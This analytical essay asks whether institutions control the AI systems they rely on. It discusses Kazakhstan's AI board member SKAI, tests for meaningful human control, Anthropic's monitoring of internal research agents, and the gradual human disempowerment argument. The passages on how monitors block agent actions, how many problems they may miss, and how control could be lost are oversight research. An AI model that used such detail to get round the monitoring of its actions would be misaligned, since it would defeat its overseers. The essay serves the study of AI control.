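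Kazakhstan's financial regulator appears to reject the idea that an AI system can serve on a company's board. An association of minority shareholders asked the regulator for an opinion and published the reply in January 2026. Under the law on joint-stock companies, only a natural person can be a director, including at state-owned companies. *В Казахстане сочли незаконным прецедент с назначением ИИ управленцем АО* (TASS, 2026) reports that the regulator also said an independent director needs professional judgement and personal responsibility. These requirements address the responsibility gap by limiting board membership to people who can answer for their votes.

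The fund kept SKAI on its board. In May, KASE's stock-exchange notice *Composition of SWF Samruk-Kazyna's Board of Directors changed* (2026) gave the board's size as eight "people". Samruk-Kazyna's own list, *Board of Directors*, still showed seven people and SKAI in late August, so the eight seem to include the software. But the fund has not been consistent about SKAI's independence. When it appointed a new director in December 2025, it counted four independent directors, which matches the number of humans with that title.

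There is more evidence of what SKAI does than of what Diella does. By early January 2026 SKAI had taken part in six board meetings, each with three to seven items, and had produced an opinion on every item. It voted for practically all of them, as did the other members, according to a fund manager quoted in BAQ.KZ's *SKAI в "Самрук-Казына"* (2026).

On a board with seven human members, SKAI's vote can change a result only if the humans split four to three, and they apparently agreed on almost everything. Its opinions could have more influence than its vote if directors read them before voting and rely on them, but the voting record would look the same if no director had read them.

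The fund's chief executive said in January 2026 that it wants AI to take part in 70 per cent of management decisions within two years, according to Profit.kz's *Қазақстанда ЖИ-шешімдерді өндірістік процестерге белсенді енгізуде* (2026). "Taking part" could mean anything from summarising a document to choosing an investment, so the fund could meet this target whether it kept control of every decision or gave up control of many.

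The people who work with SKAI will have to account for those decisions, whatever part it played in them. Kemelova (2026) reports in *Zhenis Kassymbek Appointed Head of Samruk Kazyna* that the fund got a new head on 1 December 2026. President Tokayev ordered a review of its managers' performance by the end of March 2027 on the same day, according to Ак Жайык's *Работу руководства «Самрук-Қазына» проверят до 31 марта 2027 года по поручению Токаева*.

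## How to tell an institution that steers from one that its systems direct

SKAI, the software on the board of Kazakhstan's state fund, voted the same way as the human directors on almost every item. A board could produce that record whether it had studied each question and found the software's opinion sound or had stopped studying the questions. To tell these two boards apart, one has to know how each would have voted if the opinion had been wrong or if the fund had changed its aims.

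### Tracking and tracing

Philosophers face a similar problem when they ask whether a person controlled an action. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) applies one of the philosophers' answers to machines. The paper addresses the debate on autonomous weapons, where many governments wanted humans to keep "meaningful control" but nobody had worked out in detail what that required.

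The starting point is a theory by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, on which a person controls an action only if the process that led to it would have responded to strong reasons for acting differently. A man with agoraphobia may see someone in the street who needs help, agree that he ought to go out, and stay indoors anyway. His phobia keeps his behaviour from responding to a reason he accepts.

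Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's first condition, tracking, requires the people and the machine together to behave differently when either the relevant human reasons or the relevant facts change. One of their examples is a program that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It classified them well, but it relied on the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf, so its good record did not show that it was tracking the right thing.

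The second condition is tracing. At least one person who designs or uses the system must understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and must also understand that others may rightly hold them answerable for those effects. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its weaknesses but assume that commanders will answer for its use, while the commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. The condition is not met, because no single person has both the knowledge and the sense of responsibility.

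That person doesn't have to be watching when the system acts. A drunk driver is responsible for a crash because he chose to drink, even if he could no longer control the car. Likewise, an official can meet the condition by setting a trigger in advance.

The account is too broad to determine who steers an institution, because it allows the relevant reasons to belong to any human in the chain, including designers and lawmakers. A town's flood program could count as being under human control if it followed its vendor's priorities, even though the town would not be steering. For the town to steer, the program has to respond to the town's own reasons, and someone the town employs or can consult has to understand the program.

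An institution can meet the conditions for control and still act badly. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon in an unlawful attack is in control of it and therefore culpable. Robodebt probably also meets the conditions, because income averaging served the ministers' wish for savings and officials knew how it worked.

### Changing the goals and stopping

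An institution can meet both conditions today and be unable to change anything tomorrow, so two practical tests are worth adding.

An institution passes the revision test if it can change its system's objective as well as accept or reject the system's recommendations. The result can depend on the time of year. A mayor could not alter IDR4M's formula during a storm, but the developers changed it for Kakogawa. A town that needs its vendor's help can still pass if the contract requires the vendor to make the change before the next rainy season.

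Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that people should run this kind of test before they depend on a system, to check whether it will let them do what they ought to do, and that designers have a duty to make the check possible. A pilot, for example, should find out before takeoff whether she can overrule a collision-avoidance system, because finding out in mid-air is too late.

The exit test is whether the institution can stop using the system at a cost it can bear. Nearly every institution has the legal right to stop, so the test depends on the cost. Suppose an office would have to spend 6 million to go back to working without its program. If the office counts only its own money, it will put up with a fault that costs it 5 million. A long contract, records in a format only the vendor can read, or the dismissal of experienced staff would each raise the cost of leaving, and with it the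 amount of bad advice the office will accept. The office may tolerate even more if the harm falls on claimants rather than on its own budget.

One way to keep the cost down is to maintain another way of deciding. Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, proposes that an organisation always keep a "reference process" that it has validated independently of the AI. What it then does is a weighted average:

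action = α × (the AI's recommendation) + (1 − α) × (the reference recommendation)

If the AI recommends investing 100 million in a fund, the reference process recommends 60 million and α, the weight on the AI's recommendation, is 0.7, the organisation invests 88 million. It raises α as evidence of the AI's reliability builds up and lowers it when the evidence worsens. The AI's validated record counts for much more than its stated confidence. At α = 0 the organisation returns to its old method, which is still available only because the organisation kept using it.

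Dixon tested the idea on simulated data and past market prices. When the AI was persistently poor, a simpler rule that quickly pulled decisions back to the reference process did best. Dixon's more flexible policy did best when the AI was fragile, improving or good. The tests involved no real organisation, and averaging makes little sense for a choice such as whether to evacuate a street. The general point about keeping the old method in use still applies to such choices.

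### Two housing offices with the same record

Eastport and Westport are invented cities whose housing offices use the same program. For each repair request, it recommends either an urgent visit or a place in the ordinary queue. Last month each office followed 960 of 1,000 recommendations and overrode 40.

An auditor then mixes 50 deliberately faulty recommendations, such as one that marks a gas leak as routine, into each office's work. Eastport's staff catch 40 and Westport's catch three. Fifty cases are enough to tell the offices apart, since the 95 per cent range for the share of faults caught is about 67 to 89 per cent in Eastport and 2 to 16 per cent in Westport.

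The result also changes how to interpret the original 40 overrides. Suppose 40 of the month's 1,000 ordinary recommendations were wrong, and staff caught them at the same rate as the planted errors.

| | Eastport | Westport |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations followed | 960 | 960 |
| Wrong recommendations overridden | 32 | 2 |
| Sound recommendations overridden | 8 | 38 |
| Wrong decisions after review | 16 | 76 |

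Without review, 40 decisions would have been wrong. Eastport's staff reject 80 per cent of faulty recommendations and under 1 per cent of sound ones. Westport's staff reject 6 per cent of faulty recommendations and 4 per cent of sound ones, so whether a recommendation is faulty has almost no effect on whether they reject it.

Next, both city councils resolve that homes with children under five should come first. Before the vote, these homes received 20 per cent of urgent visits in each city. Six months later they receive 35 per cent in Eastport and still 20 per cent in Westport. Eastport may have achieved this by having the vendor change the program. Its staff could then still follow 960 of every 1,000 recommendations, so the agreement rate would not reflect the change.

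Westport may have failed because a manager never passed on the resolution, not because of the program. To check, the auditor could look at work that the office plans without the program, such as replacing old boilers. If families with young children have moved up the boiler list but not the program's list, the program is the likelier explanation.

One can also make the reverse comparison and look for a time when the program changed but the institution's reasons did not. This happened in 2017, when the software used by American immigration officers stopped recommending release and the officers largely followed its recommendations.

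An institution that wanted to know which kind of office it was could collect evidence like this:

| Test | Useful records | Useful trial |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking | Dates of policy changes and software updates; reasons for a random sample of decisions, including agreements | Plant faulty recommendations; run old cases under a new priority |
| Tracing | Who answers for the system, and what they know about its limits | Ask that person to predict how the system will treat 20 new cases |
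| Revision | Who last changed a goal, why, and how long it took | Request a small change and time it |
| Exit | How many staff can do the work unaided; what the contract says about leaving | Handle a sample of cases without the system for a week |

An auditor who plants faults has to intercept any that staff miss, or a family will be left with a gas leak. Staff who know the dates of a trial will check more carefully than usual, so it should run unannounced within a period they have agreed to. Airports already run similar tests by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans of real luggage. The main weakness is that an auditor can only plant faults that somebody has thought of, so an office might catch every mislabelled gas leak and still miss an error that nobody expected.

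### Hard cases

Suppose a forecaster is right 999 times in 1,000, and a city always follows it. The staff have stopped checking individual forecasts, so they would probably miss most errors planted to test them. But the city may have chosen to work this way for good reasons, since people who second-guess such a forecaster will mostly replace right answers with wrong ones. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that someone who knowingly settles a matter by tossing a coin cannot blame the coin.

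A city that never overrides a forecast is still steering if it checks whether its policy of following the forecaster is sound and would act on a bad result. Suppose it compares 100 randomly chosen forecasts with what happened. If the error rate has risen from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 20, the check will find at least one error 99 per cent of the time, compared with about 10 per cent if the rate has not changed. Between checks, the city is exposed to any errors in the forecasts. That may be acceptable for bus timetables, but less so for floods, where collecting 100 useful cases could take decades.

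Officials who override at random are an easier case. They look independent, and their overrides prove that they can depart from the system, but they aren't steering, because their decisions don't respond to reasons. If they reject 4 per cent of recommendations by drawing lots, they will catch about two of 50 planted faults and reject sound advice just as often. The system isn't directing those rejections either, because the lottery determines them. But an institution is steering if it has a purpose for the lottery. A lender, for example, might check its program by granting loans to a few randomly chosen applicants whom the program would refuse, to find out whether they repay.

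It is harder to judge whether an institution is in control when the system has shaped the institution's priorities. Imagine a child-protection agency that has used a risk score for fifteen years. The score predicts whether a court will remove a child from home, and the agency's managers, most of whom arrived after the score was introduced, now take "risk" to mean the chance of removal. Their decisions follow their reasons, and they could change the score if they wanted to, but the score itself may be why they don't want to.

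Fischer and Ravizza's theory requires that the process behind a decision be the person's own, which rules out brainwashing and other manipulation. But people always get their priorities from somewhere, including teachers, colleagues and earlier advisers, and nobody thinks a doctor is brainwashed because a textbook shaped her idea of a good outcome. It would help to know whether the managers still hear from sources the program does not control, such as families' complaints and studies of how children fare later, and whether these have ever changed their minds. An auditor could also check whether the agency's stated priorities shifted soon after software updates with no other obvious cause. Such evidence could raise or lower suspicion, but I know of no point at which influence becomes direction, and the criteria do not give one.

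The last case is an agency that is allowed to switch its system off but no longer has the staff to manage without it. Suppose it once had 60 caseworkers, who handled 3,000 cases a month, and now has eight. Without the program, those eight could handle 400 cases a month at the old pace, leaving 2,600 people waiting, so the agency fails the exit test. It may still pass the other tests if the eight understand the program, catch its errors and can get its goals changed.

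The program does not seem to direct this agency, even though the agency cannot manage without it. A hospital cannot manage without electricity, and the power company does not run it. But the hospital doesn't need the power company's advice on whom to treat, while the agency does need advice from its program. The agency steers only as long as it can revise the program, and it has no protection if the vendor refuses a change, doubles the price or goes bankrupt. Its right to switch the program off may then be little more than what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option, because using it would do so much damage.

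### What it means that Claude "leads"

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic uses "leads" for a level of automation, though the word sounds like a claim about authority.

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the levels come from a scale by the research group Epoch AI. At AL0, AI plays no part in a task. At AL3 it "collaborates", doing large portions of the task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads" and can complete most of the task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. At AL5 no human is in the loop. More than 90 per cent of Anthropic's work was at AL3 or above, and none of the work it measured was at AL5.

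Supervision is therefore part of the definition of leading. Readers can't judge how well humans supervise this work from Anthropic's statement that they do. A researcher who tests every result and one who approves results out of habit would both be supervising AL4 work, and the housing offices in Eastport and Westport could receive the same rating.

Anthropic based the index on Slack messages and other internal records, and used its own models to rate them. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of having AI evaluate AI-generated work. The rating could be too high if the records capture everything an agent did but not the conversation in which two researchers decided what to try, or too low if people describe Claude's ideas as their own.

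In a separate study of its coding tool, Anthropic checked a model's classifications of sessions against automatic logs. In more than 90 per cent of the sessions that the model labelled as creating or modifying code, the logs recorded a code change. But no log records who had the idea behind a change. To check a model's ratings on that point, Anthropic could ask researchers to rate a sample of their own tasks without seeing the model's answers. Such a survey would need careful design. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, found that an earlier Anthropic survey of how staff used its models provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its sample size and the framing of its questions.

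A single percentage also combines tasks that differ greatly in how much they affect control. Epoch AI has proposed a standard list of AI research tasks that could separate, for example, writing the code for an experiment from deciding which experiment to run next. If Claude leads only the coding, people still choose the direction of the research, but leading even a few per cent of the choices about what to study could matter more than leading all the coding. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that existing evidence is not good enough to measure or forecast the automation of AI research.

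Anthropic's monitoring figures are better evidence about supervision than the index is. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. A monitor checked every action before it happened. Across more than a billion decisions, it blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000. A second system reviewed the agents' activity afterwards and flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. About 50 of those, or one in 2,000, went to a person each week.

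People also see the agents' work while doing their own jobs, so human attention to the agents is not limited to the 50 transcripts. The number of blocked actions does not measure how many harmful ones the monitor missed, but planted faults could give an estimate. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its own employees. Those evaluators would be well placed to run such a trial.

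In a review published in November, METR used about eleven weeks of internal data and interviews with staff to study how fast Anthropic was improving its models. According to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR estimated that performance on well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its best guess was that AI itself was responsible for the speed-up. The estimate is very uncertain. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives METR's range as about 1.3 to 3 times, and METR warned that the speed-up might not extend to messier work.

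Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said METR had concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. If so, people still do some of the work that sets the direction. But Anthropic removed a good deal from the public version of METR's work. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish accepted that the omissions make the work harder to check, and argued that publishing the details would help others go faster.

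On the revision test, Anthropic is better placed than any of its customers, because it trains Claude and can train it differently. Whether the training produces the goals Anthropic intends is a separate and difficult question. Anthropic does less well on the exit test. If a developer's speed had doubled entirely because of AI, giving up AI assistance would halve its present pace while its competitors kept theirs. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes "intense competitive pressure" on each company not to slow down alone. OpenAI halted some of its training for two weeks in August, so a developer can withstand a short stop, but nobody has tried a long one.

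### Losing control without anyone taking it

Anthropic has described a future in which AI keeps making research more efficient but humans keep "directional control", and it sees itself on that path. Companies of 100 people could then do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000, according to The Decoder. Even at 10,000, each person would have to oversee work that once took 100 full-time employees, with 24 minutes of a 40-hour week for each employee's share.

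Even if they steered their systems perfectly, the other 9,900 people would still have lost the influence that employees have over a company that needs them. Employees can refuse an order, go on strike, talk to a journalist or leave, and the company has to take this into account. Tracking, tracing, revision and exit concern only the relation between an institution and its systems, not whether the institution still has any reason to serve people.

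Jan Kulveit and colleagues made an argument about this in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). In outline, it runs as follows:

1. States, firms and other institutions serve people partly because they depend on people's labour, taxes, spending and consent.
2. AI will become able to supply much of what people now supply, often at lower cost.
3. Institutions that use AI in this way will tend to outcompete those that don't, so most will do so whatever their leaders would prefer.
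4. As institutions come to need people less, people lose influence over them, and formal controls such as voting lose some of their force too.
5. Losses in one area make losses in others more likely. A firm with few workers and large profits, for example, can spend more on lobbying and has fewer people inside it to object.
6. Eventually people may no longer be able to reverse the process.

Each step in the argument could be a sensible choice by a manager or minister who remains in charge of the software, so the argument does not require any AI system to seek power or disobey.

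A example with invented figures shows how the loss of influence might work. Suppose a government gets 60 per cent of its revenue from taxes on wages. A month-long general strike would cost it about 5 per cent of a year's revenue, stop the trains and close the schools. If wages later supply only 10 per cent of revenue and machines run the trains, the same strike would cost less than 1 per cent and cause much less disruption. Workers would still have the right to strike, but the government would have far less reason to negotiate with them.

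Competition could push institutions in this direction, and so could their leaders. The United Arab Emirates, for example, will judge its ministers partly on how fast they adopt AI agents.

Pensioners vote, and shareholders collect dividends from companies they have never visited, which suggests that people do not need to be useful to hold power. If AI makes everyone rich, people could live as owners and voters. But both groups rely on courts, police and parliaments that still depend on a working population. It is much less certain that their claims to votes and dividends would hold if hardly anyone's work were needed.

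States that live on oil revenue are a partial comparison, because they depend less on taxing their citizens. Many of them are authoritarian, which fits the argument, but political scientists disagree about whether oil wealth itself causes authoritarian rule. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that good institutions can survive such a change if they are in place beforehand. Even the richest oil states still need people to staff their armies and offices, so they don't show what would happen in a state that could do without them.

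Economists might object to the second step. Even if AI were better than people at everything, it would make sense to use scarce computing power where its advantage is greatest and leave the remaining work to people. There would probably still be jobs, but they could pay very little. If an AI can do a clerk's monthly work for 50 dollars, an employer has little reason to pay a clerk much more, and a clerk who threatens to resign has little leverage. Jobs where customers insist on a human may be an exception.

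A more hopeful objection is that AI could give ordinary people more influence. Someone who received a Robodebt notice might have used a good AI assistant to find the averaging error and write the appeal in an afternoon. If everyone had such help, officials would find it harder to wear people down. I find this persuasive for disputes between a person and an office, but less so for competition between companies. Each company may have excellent advice that everyone would be better off slowing down, and still lose if it slows down alone. *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement signed by employees of AI companies, asked the American government to support international work on tools for pacing AI development because the signatories saw no way for one company to do it. The statement is evidence that the competitive pressure is real, and it shows that people inside the companies have noticed the danger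 while they can still do something about it.

The final step, to permanent disempowerment, is the weakest. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) stress in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that delegation alone is not permanent disempowerment, since people may keep effective decision rights, alternatives to the system and institutions that can revise the arrangement. Anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment has to explain why all of these would fail, and evidence for an earlier step does not establish a later one.

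Robodebt supports both sides here. People ended it with the help of courts that did not depend on the program, but doing so took four years. A gradual loss of influence would be harder to stop, because each step brings immediate benefits and no single step seems serious enough to oppose. Whether people would act in time probably depends on how many courts, newsrooms and public offices could still work without the systems they were trying to restrain.
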